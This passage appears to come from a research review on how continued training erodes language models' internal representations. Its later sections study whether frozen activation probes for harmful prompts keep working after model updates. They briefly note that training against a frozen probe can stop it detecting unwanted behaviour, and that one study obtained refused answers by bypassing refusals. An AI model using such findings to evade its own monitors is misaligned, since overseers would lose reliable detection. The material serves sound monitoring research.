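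All these runs used a constant learning rate. Practitioners often lower the rate during training, which would reduce the random movement. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the √t calculation predicts as much random movement as a run a third as long at the full rate.

### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues also retrained copies of the model on the full grammar and measured how long the copies took to generate deleted rules at nearly the original rate. Copies made after the rules were suppressed but before their representations were lost relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model learned them from scratch. Hetherington and Seidenberg had looked for this kind of saving in their addition network.

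The advantage shrank as training on the reduced grammar continued. The latest copy relearned only the top-level rules faster than a new model learned them, and was slower on the other three levels. Every copy was slower than a new model on the bottom-level rules, because a new model learns them almost immediately, while the trained model first has to undo their suppression.

Relearning time is an imperfect measure of how much a model has retained. It began to rise as the model assigned less and less probability to the deleted rules, while the linear probe was still almost perfectly accurate. These results come from a single run.

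### A bilingual model that trains only on English

To test natural language, the researchers built documents that switched randomly between English and French between sentences, machine-translating the sentences that changed language. They trained a transformer with about 34 million weights on 3.28 billion tokens of this text, then continued training it on English documents only, so French corresponds to the deleted rules.

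The model stopped producing French well before step 100. By step 100, it had processed about 3.3 million tokens of English, a thousandth of the amount of text used in its pretraining.

To test the model's representations of French, the researchers compared its activations for ordinary French sentences with those for the same sentences with all but the first and last words shuffled. A model that stops distinguishing between the two has lost some of its ability to represent what a sentence means. The similarity between the two sets of activations rose quickly only after about 100 steps. Until then, a relevant French passage helped the model predict what came next as much as a relevant English passage did. By the end of the 100,000 steps, the benefit of French context had fallen almost to the level of a model never trained on French.

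Relearning French became harder over the same period. When training returned to bilingual text after 100 steps of English, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed far more training, almost as much as a model that had previously seen only English. The English-only model still learned French faster than one with random initial weights, presumably because the two languages share some structure.

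The pattern also appeared when the model continued training on French only and when the researchers turned off weight decay. It appeared again with English and Turkish, whose grammars differ much more, so it doesn't depend on close similarity between the languages.

These experiments show the order of events in natural language but not its cause. The further training used a single learning rate, so the experiments couldn't test whether the loss of French took time proportional to 1/η². The gap between the two changes was also much shorter than in the grammar experiment. Noise may not be the only explanation, because the bilingual model used the same embeddings for input and output. Training that lowered the scores of French words could therefore also have changed the input embeddings of French text.

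Results from larger pretrained models were more mixed. Luo and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a code-writing model, on Python files with a single style of indentation or of string formatting. The restyling did not change what the programs did, so only the range of styles narrowed. A similar separation between output and representations appeared in only some cases.

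### New data, larger models and reinforcement learning

The delay may not occur when new training contradicts what the model has learned. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar with new random ones. Early in training, the activations came to depend much less on the hidden symbols around and above that level, and the model then slowly relearned them. The test used the new grammar, so it doesn't show that the old representations were gone. But training clearly disrupted the model's processing of the upper levels as well as its output.

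Switching a model from one language to another is a similar case. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that prediction error on the first language rose sharply after such a switch and stayed high. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied speech recognition models trained on German and then on French. To track German, they fed the models' changing activations into the original German decoder, which writes out the words. Within 4,000 steps, the decoder's accuracy had fallen to 25.9%, close to its accuracy on shuffled input (25.4%).

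The models kept some information about German sounds, mainly in the lowest four of the encoder's twelve layers. The amount levelled off during the French training, even though the learning rate never decreased. French speech may have used the same low-level features, which would have protected them. The retained information helped only slightly with relearning German. These models needed 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French, and 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English.

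Evidence from models with billions of parameters comes mostly from unlearning, which deliberately trains a model to forget specified data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied 100 successive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, training it to increase its error on the data. At a learning rate of 0.000005, its accuracy on the data fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and brief retraining on the same data raised it to 80.0%. At six times that rate, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%. Before retraining, unlearning had moved the activations more than ten times as far at the higher rate as at the lower one.

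Large models can therefore also stop producing the outputs they learned long before that loss becomes hard to reverse. But unlearning trains the model directly against the old data, so these results don't show whether accumulated noise would cause the same damage during ordinary training.

The two-timescales experiments used only supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate a correct next token. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised training when both reach the same performance on the new task. They attribute the difference to smaller changes in the model's answers on that task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes it to training on the model's own recent answers, and finds that the usual penalty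 for moving away from the original model isn't needed. But smaller changes in the output don't guarantee that representations last longer. In the grammar experiment, the representations deteriorated on the same schedule even after the researchers stopped the push that was changing the output.

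## Continued pretraining and the output embeddings

In the grammar experiments, the later text used only rules that the model already knew. But developers usually continue pretraining (further next-token training on a new body of text) to teach a model a language or subject that it handles badly, and the new text may contain few of the words in the old one. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained language models further on Korean and traced a large part of the forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens (words and word fragments) that were rare in the new text. This resembles the readout failure in image classifiers whose tasks share an output layer, but other results in the paper show that the readout is only part of the problem.

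Han and colleagues measured forgetting in nats, as the rise in a model's prediction error on the kinds of text it was trained on earlier, mainly English and code. A rise of 0.69 nats means the probability the model gives the correct next token has typically halved.

### Why the row for an absent token moves

If h is the model's final activation and w_t is the row of the output embeddings for token t, the token's score is w_t · h. The softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities p_t that add up to 1. When the correct next token is y, the gradient of the error for each row is

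(p_t − 1) h for the correct token, t = y

p_t h for every other token

Gradient descent moves the correct token's row towards the activation h and all the other rows away from it. If the new text is Korean and never contains "river", every position in the text moves the row for "river" slightly away from the activation at that position. An input embedding changes only when its token appears in the text. In five models with separate input and output embeddings, 35 to 51% of the input-embedding weights never received a gradient during the Korean training, whereas every output-embedding weight did.

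With plain gradient descent these pushes would be tiny, because a model gives "river" almost no probability in the middle of a Korean sentence. But these models trained with Adam, and its division by the gradient's size keeps steady steps close to the learning rate η even when the gradient is tiny:

step = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, and v is a running average of its square. The constant ε prevents division by zero and is normally 10⁻⁸. The table shows the calculation for three invented weights, with gradients of roughly the sizes that Han and colleagues measured.

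| Weight | m | √v | Step with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step with ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output row of an absent token, steady gradient | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.83 η | 0.0005 η |
| Weight elsewhere, steady gradient | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 η | 0.17 η |
| Weight elsewhere, gradient that keeps changing sign | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.10 η | 0.017 η |

The gradient in the second row is 400 times as large as in the first, but with the usual ε the step is only 1.2 times as large. A gradient that keeps changing sign mostly cancels out in m but not in √v, so the third weight moves much less than the absent token's weight. Measurements over 120 training steps are consistent with this: net movement was 67 to 90% of the total distance travelled among weights with the smallest √v, and 25 to 43% among those with the largest.

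*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) had found the same amplification in models trained from scratch. In these models, v was roughly proportional to how often a token occurred, so a token 100 times rarer than another gets steps about 10 times as large for the same gradient. The gradients for all the rows add up to zero at every position because the probabilities add up to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row where it is, but Adam scales the rows unequally, so the average drifts. After training on 20 billion tokens, the average row of a model with 125 million parameters was 82% as long as a typical row. With the same v for every row, it was 3% as long.

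In the Korean experiments, the rows for tokens absent from the training text moved together, because activations for Korean text share a large component. A single direction accounted for 66 to 81% of these rows' squared movement in three models, compared with 3 to 13% for tokens that appeared often. This common shift is in the readout, whereas the one Palit and colleagues reported was in the activations for old facts.

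### Freezing one group of weights at a time

These rows could move without causing forgetting, so Han and colleagues tested whether they do cause it. They trained each model on 40 million tokens of Korean in separate runs, freezing a different group of weights at its pretrained values in each run. They grouped the weights by location and by the size of √v in an ordinary run. "Body" means everything except the input and output embeddings. The table shows the share of forgetting that each freeze removed and, in brackets, the change in how much Korean the model learned.

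| Model | Output embeddings, small √v | Body, small √v | Body, medium √v | Body, large √v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 31.4% (+5.2%) | 2.7% (+8.6%) | −28.8% (−17.6%) | 56.3% (−40.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51.0% (+4.4%) | 0.2% (0.0%) | 4.9% (−2.9%) | 26.8% (−36.3%) |
| OLMo 2 1B | 31.3% (+1.6%) | 0.7% (−0.3%) | 36.9% (−8.8%) | 25.5% (−1.0%) |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 37.0% (+0.1%) | 0.2% (−0.5%) | 28.4% (−4.9%) | 57.0% (−13.5%) |
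| Pythia 1.4B | 33.7% (+2.0%) | −1.3% (+0.3%) | 20.7% (−5.4%) | 43.8% (−23.8%) |

Freezing the output weights with small √v removed about a third to a half of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference. Qwen uses a single table for both, so their effects can't be separated there. The body has far fewer weights with such small √v, but even freezing as many weights in the body as in the output layer reduced forgetting by only 0.4 to 12.3%.

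But the table doesn't show that most forgetting comes from the output embeddings, because in three of the five models, freezing the body weights with large √v removed more of it. Han and colleagues emphasise that freezing those weights usually also greatly reduced learning, which makes the output layer the better place to intervene. OLMo is an exception, and where to intervene is a separate question from where forgetting arises. The percentages also aren't shares of a total, because freezing one group changes how the others train. For TinyLlama, the three largest add up to 122%.

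When the researchers froze TinyLlama's entire output layer, its forgetting fell from 0.355 to 0.188 nats. The forgetting that remained, more than half of the original amount, must come from changes in the body or the input embeddings.

### When the output embeddings matter

How much the output layer matters depends on the new text. Han and colleagues measured what share of the old text consisted of tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. With Pythia's vocabulary, this share was 34% for mathematical text, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting increased in the same order in all three models they compared. The Korean runs used higher learning rates, which exaggerates the differences, but at equal rates Pythia 410M still forgot about twice as much after Korean as after code (0.66 and 0.32 nats, on slightly different test texts). The share predicted differences in forgetting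 between models less well.

English instructions introduce few new tokens. When the two smaller Pythia models were trained on them, freezing the output layer prevented only 0.3% and 2.7% of the forgetting, while freezing the feedforward layers prevented 28% and 40%.

This may help explain why the results differ from those of Zheng and colleagues, who reduced forgetting by freezing the bottom layers. On Korean, freezing Qwen's six lowest layers made forgetting slightly worse and reduced learning by 11%. Zheng and colleagues' old and new questions about invented people had similar wording and kinds of answer, so few output rows would have lacked examples.

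### Slowing down the output layer

As a remedy, Han and colleagues propose raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer only. In the worked example, this reduces the absent token's step from 0.83 η to 0.0005 η. Raising ε everywhere would also make a typical body weight's steps about six times smaller and slow learning. The table shows forgetting after 40 million tokens of Korean.

| Model | Usual ε | Larger ε in the output layer | Forgetting removed |
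|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.664 nats | 0.373 nats | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.629 nats | 0.202 nats | 67.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.137 nats | 0.689 nats | 39.4% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.361 nats | 0.187 nats | 48.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.473 nats | 0.261 nats | 44.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.109 nats | 0.044 nats | 60.2% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.101 nats | 0.035 nats | 65.3% |

Averaged over the runs in the table, the models learned at least as much Korean with the larger ε as with the smaller one. An eighth model, Pythia 160M, broke down at the learning rate where it learned the most Korean, and the larger ε made its forgetting worse. At a lower learning rate, the larger ε removed 73% of the forgetting. Results for Pythia 410M were also unstable. The reduction in forgetting ranged from 5% to 47% over six runs, and the model also learned less Korean in the runs with the smallest reductions.

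The two largest models forgot little, but they had also trained on very few new tokens for their size. As Pythia 6.9B went from 40 million to 160 million new tokens, its forgetting grew from 0.24 to 0.31 nats, and the share of it that the remedy removed rose from 54% to 62%.

A larger ε slows most of the output layer, not only the rows of rare tokens. But freezing only the rows of tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times reduced forgetting by a similar amount, which supports the rare-token explanation. Raising ε also limited the drop in benchmark scores. In an earlier test with mathematical text, a little replay and a smaller increase in ε, Pythia 6.9B's average score on five benchmarks fell from 65.9% to 62.7% with ordinary training, but only to 65.4% with the larger ε.

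Experiments with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which restrict training to small matrices added to the model, show that changing the output layer can greatly increase forgetting. TinyLlama forgot 0.06 nats when the adapters left the output layer alone and 1.02 nats when they could change it. Raising ε reduced the 1.02 to 0.08. But adapters use high learning rates, and TinyLlama forgot 5.13 nats when trained at the same rate without adapters and with its output layer frozen. Changes to the rest of the model alone can therefore cause even more forgetting.

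### Why moving the rows back doesn't help

Moving the rows back repaired little of the forgetting, so the damage was not simply that some rows had moved. Han and colleagues tested this in three models after training on Korean. They subtracted part of the shared movement from the rows of all tokens that had never appeared in that training, using whichever amount worked best. This recovered 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting.

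Subtracting all of the shared movement left forgetting almost unchanged and erased between 8% and 134% of what the models had learned about Korean. Above 100%, a model predicts Korean worse than it did before the training. When everything except the shared movement was subtracted, the models kept nearly all their Korean, but forgetting grew to between 1.6 and 2.4 times its earlier size. In a run with 1% replay, resetting Qwen's absent rows completely also increased forgetting, by 12% early in training and by 69% at the end.

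Han and colleagues infer that the rows contain both drift and compensation. In their view, the drift is a shared movement that mostly helps the model predict Korean, and the compensation consists of smaller, token-specific changes that keep the drift from harming predictions on old text. On this account, editing the rows upsets the balance between the two, while raising ε during training makes that balance unnecessary.

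The runs without replay probably did not train such compensation directly, because these tokens were never the correct answer and the model was never rewarded for raising their scores. The token-specific changes might still protect old text, but only as a by-product of training on Korean.

The rows and the body may instead have adapted to each other. The gradient that the output layer passes down to the activation h is

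Σ_t p_t w_t − w_y

The body's gradients depend on the output embedding rows, so when the rows drift, the body trains differently too. Suppose a token's row starts at (1, 0) and the activation for some English sentence starts at (2, 0), which gives a score of 2. If training changes the row to (0.5, 0.5) and the activation to (1, 3), the score is still 2, but restoring the original row would lower it to 1. Like a frozen probe, the old row fails because it was fitted to activations that have since changed.

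The Qwen run with replay gives some evidence that the body compensates. The average activation for old text moved partly along the same direction as the absent rows, with a cosine of 0.25, where chance would give about 0.03. This is below the threshold of 0.3 that Han and colleagues had set in advance, so they draw no conclusion either way.

A simpler possibility is that the repair was too narrow. It reset only the rows of tokens that never appeared, but the rows of rare tokens drift too, and the TinyLlama result shows that part of the forgetting doesn't involve the readout at all. This can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why resetting the rows made things worse.

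The 39 to 68% that the remedy removes is therefore the share of forgetting that depends on letting the output layer train normally. Fixing the output layer afterwards may not recover the same share, because by then some of the damage may be in the body, even if drifting rows set it off. Moving all of Qwen's weights part of the way back to their original values did recover 11 to 81% of the forgetting, but it also lost 1 to 30% of the new learning. As with Palit and colleagues' edits, though, partly undoing the training would reduce forgetting whatever its cause.

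Refitting the whole output layer on old text, while holding the changed body fixed, would distinguish these possibilities better. Han and colleagues didn't do this or train any probes on the activations. Apart from the movement of the rows and one comparison of average activations, their evidence about forgetting is prediction error and benchmark scores.

### Capacity and replay

Marek and colleagues also measured only loss and accuracy, but they identified a different limit, the model's capacity. In their English-to-Spanish experiments, they added a penalty for changing the models' predictions on replayed text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little capacity left and could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Slowing the output layer's updates would not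 create more capacity, so it seems unlikely to remove this kind of forgetting.

The penalty works very well when a model has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, already tuned to follow instructions, to write the hardware language Verilog. Penalising changes in its predictions on general text almost eliminated the decline on three knowledge benchmarks, even when the model had generated that text itself. Han and colleagues used no old text and applied a similar penalty to the new Korean text instead. This removed 96% of the forgetting but also at least 95% of the learning, because it held the model's predictions fixed on the text it was supposed to learn.

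### How much the body loses

Refitted probes give more direct evidence about the body. In *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022) trained BERT and its variant RoBERTa on scientific abstracts in five stages. They then fitted a linear probe for an unrelated task, judging whether a sentence answers a question. They ran a similar test on image networks, training them further on photographs of plants and animals and then testing them on recognising household objects.

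| Network | Further training | Refitted probe before | After five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Predicting hidden words | 69.43% | 67.55% |
| BERT | Predicting hidden words | 77.87% | 73.44% |
| BEiT, a vision transformer | Predicting hidden parts of images | 52.75% | 52.51% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | Classifying labelled images | 91.90% | 48.25% |
| ResNet-101 | Classifying labelled images | 82.50% | 22.01% |

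Guessing scores about 50% on the question task, so the losses were modest: RoBERTa lost about 10% of its advantage over guessing and BERT about 16%. Cossu and colleagues attribute the contrast with the last two networks to training on labels, since BEiT and ViT have similar architectures. BEiT's features were also much less useful for the task from the start, so it had less to lose. The abstracts were in English, like most of the earlier training data, and training on a new language may do more damage.

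In *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning* (2023), Yun Luo, Zhen Yang and colleagues studied what kinds of information language models lose. They fine-tuned BERT and similar models on a series of classification tasks rather than continuing their pretraining. After each task, they fitted new probes to all twelve layers of BERT. Some probes tested syntax, such as the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, and others tested meaning, such as whether two sentences were paraphrases.

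Most changes were in layers 6 to 12, and probe accuracy fell more for syntax than for meaning. After one sequence of four tasks, accuracy on BERT's last layer was on average 6.5% lower than originally for syntax and 0.7% lower for meaning. For RoBERTa, the drops were 20.0% and 11.3%. Training BERT last on judging whether sentences were grammatical restored some of the lost information and raised a few syntactic probes above their original accuracy. The probes were small neural networks, so linear probes might have shown larger losses.

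In the same sequence, replay raised BERT's final average accuracy across the tasks from 48% to 68%, but probes for syntax and meaning performed worse on its representations than they did without replay. The replayed examples came from the classification tasks, so they protected performance on those tasks but not BERT's general knowledge of language.

The location of the damage may also depend on which ability is tested. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) moved one group of layers at a time back towards its original weights after multilingual continued pretraining. Moving the last group back hardly affected reading comprehension but changed translation performance by amounts that varied with language family and translation direction.

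### Changes in geometry and direction

In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B in turn on general instructions, mathematics, code and refusals of unsafe requests, mostly with low-rank adapters, and measured the overall shape of its activations. Effective rank, which measures how evenly the activations vary across the available directions, fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Similarity to the original activations, measured by CKA, fell from 1.00 to 0.72. The model's score after brief training on a further task fell from 71.0 to 60.7.

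Liu and colleagues conclude that the narrowing makes later learning harder. Their evidence is weak, because they report the scores for each stage without error bars, and for several checks they list expected interpretations but no detailed results. Effective rank, like CKA, can change without any loss of linearly available information.

*Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) compared the directions of activations in models that learned English and then German or Finnish. In the transformer layers, activations for English kept a similarity of 0.76 to 0.87 to their earlier versions, but in the embedding layer the similarity was close to zero after one epoch and negative after two. Large changes in the embeddings need not be the main cause of forgetting, since freezing the input embeddings had almost no effect in the Korean experiments.

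*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) reports measurements of activations just before the output layer over seven rounds of training. More than 96% of the squared change in the activations came from changes in direction rather than length. With one training method, the typical change on mathematical text was 97% as large as the original activation, equivalent to a turn of about 58 degrees if the activation kept its length. Yet this method improved the model's predictions on mathematical text more than any other. CKA ranked the methods differently from the direct measure of change, as expected, since it ignores rotation.

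These measurements describe whole activations, and most of the change may be common to all of them. None of the studies tracked the direction that separates examples with a particular property from those without it.

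## Applying an old probe to a retrained language model

Reusing a linear probe on a retrained model requires knowing how far the concept direction has moved and how much accuracy the probe has lost as a result. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both for probes that detect harmful requests. The direction turned considerably, but the old probes worked about as well as before. Other studies found larger losses in accuracy, especially when a probe also kept its old threshold.

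### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos trained probes on four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied each probe unchanged to two retrained versions of its model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version, which answers requests in a chat. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

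Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, a safe prompt might ask how to kill a Python process, and an unsafe one how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, then trained each probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so that its training data included no prompts of the kind in the test group. A second test used OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 655 toxic ones.

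The table shows AUC on XSTest and the angle between the old and new concept directions. AUC, called "ranking" in the two-dimensional example, is the share of safe-unsafe prompt pairs in which the probe scores the unsafe prompt higher. It does not depend on the threshold.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Old probe, base model | Old probe, successor | Refitted probe, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
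| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
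| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The old probes may have become slightly worse, because XSTest is small and the uncertainty intervals include a loss of up to about 0.045 in one of the distilled models.

The old probes held steady partly because the successors separated the classes better than the base models did. In the distilled Llama, a refitted probe scored about 0.02 higher than the original probe had on the base model, so representation forgetting was negative. Misalignment lowered the old probe's score by about 0.03, which nearly cancelled that gain. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, refitting increased the improvement from 0.027 to 0.052. Refitting can therefore help even when the old probe's score is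 stable.

A probe that only detects alarming words might transfer easily, because both models receive the same words. Tsatsos tested for this with classifiers given only the text. The best reached 0.728 on XSTest, far below the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, while the probes on the base models scored between 0.669 and 0.840, so some of those probes may have relied largely on wording.

### What a rotation should cost

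Suppose that in the new model the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds. Each has standard deviation σ in every direction, and their means are a distance D apart along a direction u of length 1. An old probe whose weights w also have length 1 gives an activation x the score w · x + b. The mean scores of the two classes then differ by

D (w · u) = D cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and u. Within each class, the scores have standard deviation σ whichever way w points, because the clouds are round. The class separation, which is the distance between the mean scores in standard deviations, is therefore

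d′ = (D / σ) cos θ

A probe pointing along u would have a separation of D/σ, so the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the available separation. When θ is 30 degrees, this is 87%.

If the scores follow bell curves, the separation also determines the AUC:

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score alone. If the best probe for a model would have an AUC of 0.93, the formula gives the following values.

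| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.93 |
| 17° | 96% | 0.92 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.90 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.89 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.77 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

Even the largest rotation in these models should therefore cause a loss of only about 0.04. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that refitted probes achieved, somewhat more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles. The difference was clearly larger than the uncertainty in only one of the four distilled models. On the instruction-tuned models, the old probes kept more than predicted in two and less in the other two.

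Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weight vector, w. The probe's score depends only on movement along w, so a perpendicular change does not affect it. Suppose the class means move from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0.58) and (−1, −0.58), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. The line between the means has turned by 30 degrees, but the scores are the same as before.

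A refitted probe could also use the second coordinate. If both coordinates have noise of standard deviation 1, refitting raises the separation from 2 to 2.31, and the old probe achieves 87% of that, as the cosine rule predicts. If the second coordinate has noise of standard deviation 3, refitting raises the separation only to 2.04, and the old probe achieves 98% of that. The old probes could therefore have done better than the cosine rule predicts because the classes moved apart mainly along noisy directions, where refitting adds little separation.

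Distillation seems to rotate many directions in these models by 30 to 35 degrees, not just the harmfulness direction. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from every way of dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four, and the other three from whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Distillation rotated most of these directions about as much as the harmfulness direction, and it rotated the prompt-length direction more than the harmfulness direction in all four models.

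### Stable rankings, broken thresholds

To flag prompts, a probe needs a score threshold. Tsatsos set one on XSTest that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts. When the model stayed the same but the prompts were toxic ones from OR-Bench, that threshold caught only 19 to 34%, because these prompts received lower scores. The probe's ranking of prompts also got worse on OR-Bench, but much less than the drop in detection would suggest.

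Retraining can have the same effect on unchanged prompts. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled models, although AUC had hardly changed.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while they replaced one public model with another. In the first group of comparisons, mostly from base models to their instruction-tuned versions, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second group, mostly between models that were already instruction-tuned, that share at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one.

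The largest increase in the share of harmless prompts flagged, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version. AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. When version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned Mistral replaced version 0.1, the probe flagged over 90% fewer harmless prompts, but it also caught only 36.5% of harmful ones, down from 73.8%. AUC again changed little, from 0.978 to 0.973.

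Most of these failures came mainly from a shift and stretch in the scores of the harmless prompts, which the common shift that Palit and colleagues described would produce. Shire and Kim took the old scores and adjusted only their mean and standard deviation to match the new ones. This predicted the change in the share flagged to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests, including 17 of the 22 where the share had at least doubled or halved. In the first group, choosing a new threshold from the new scores of stored harmless prompts brought the share flagged back to within 4% of its target on average.

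### When the ranking fails too

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found many cases where a probe got worse after a model update and a new threshold could not fix it. Duan froze probes for harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and XSTest's unsafe prompts, then updated chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B in twelve ways. Duan then counted how often a probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05.

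Storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation) caused such a drop in only 1 to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters did so in 43% of tests, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%. Across all updates, the drop occurred in 57% of tests for personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for XSTest.

The dataset may therefore explain part of the contrast with Tsatsos, whose probes were trained on XSTest. Duan also tested six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos chose layers where the base model separated the classes well. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that XSTest probes also performed clearly worse after Qwen2.5 models were trained to refuse unsafe requests. Probes that combined six layers and used activations expressed relative to fixed reference points lost much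 less performance.

The information usually survived retraining. In 42 of Duan's tests, refitting the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. A linear map from the new activations to the old ones, fitted without labels, also worked well. For harmful prompts, it restored the old probe's AUC to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 on the original model. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations failed. Duan counted all 111 failing probes as repaired, but used a lenient standard that required only recovering half the lost AUC or reaching an AUC of 0.70.

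Refitting sometimes recovers less. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's fell to 0.792. Representation forgetting therefore accounts for 0.072 of the frozen probe's drop, and misalignment for 0.078. But in a preliminary run by Tsatsos, models trained with reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their base models, and AUC changed by at most 0.002. The type of training alone is therefore a poor predictor of how a probe's score will change.

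Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested probes that predict a number instead of a class. They asked the base versions of two Gemma 2 models and Yi 6B for figures that chat models usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They trained probes to predict these answers from the activations for a neutral sentence about the country or occupation. They then applied the probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with answers they got by bypassing the refusals.

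For many questions, the old probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models. Some did much worse, especially on political figures and invented names, though the chat model's own probes were often poor in those cases too. Failures are hard to interpret because the chat model may answer differently from the base model, and the old probe could still be predicting the base model's answer. Good scores don't rule out a constant shift in the predictions, because the measure was correlation, which, like AUC, stays the same if every prediction is too high by the same amount.

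Training can also deliberately move activations away from a probe, by using the frozen probe's score as the training target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that the frozen probe can then stop detecting the unwanted behaviour while a refitted probe still detects it.

### A new prompt can break a probe

A probe can fail even if the model's weights never change. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or attacking someone's identity. They improved its performance in three ways without changing its weights: rewriting the instruction, placing learned vectors before the text, and adding learned vectors to the attention step of every layer.

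Probes trained with the original instruction had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.83 with that instruction and 0.16 to 0.73 with the adapted prompts. Retraining the probes raised the lower scores to between 0.74 and 0.80, so the information was still there. Adding meaningless padding to the prompt also made the old probes perform worse, although it didn't help with the task. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything new.

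Some of these failures may come from the probes' thresholds. F1 depends on the threshold, and Aleksandrov and colleagues don't report AUC, which doesn't depend on it. About a third of the comments should have received no label, and leaving such a comment unlabelled counted as fully correct, so a probe that never assigned a label would have scored about 0.33. To score 0.16, a probe must have wrongly labelled many harmless comments, as it would if its outputs had shifted upwards.

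In an early layer, the average change accounted for 95 to 98% of the squared change in the activations, with both padding and the adapted prompts. In a later layer, it accounted for 48 to 68%. Subtracting the average would therefore remove most of the change in the early layer but leave much of it in the later one.

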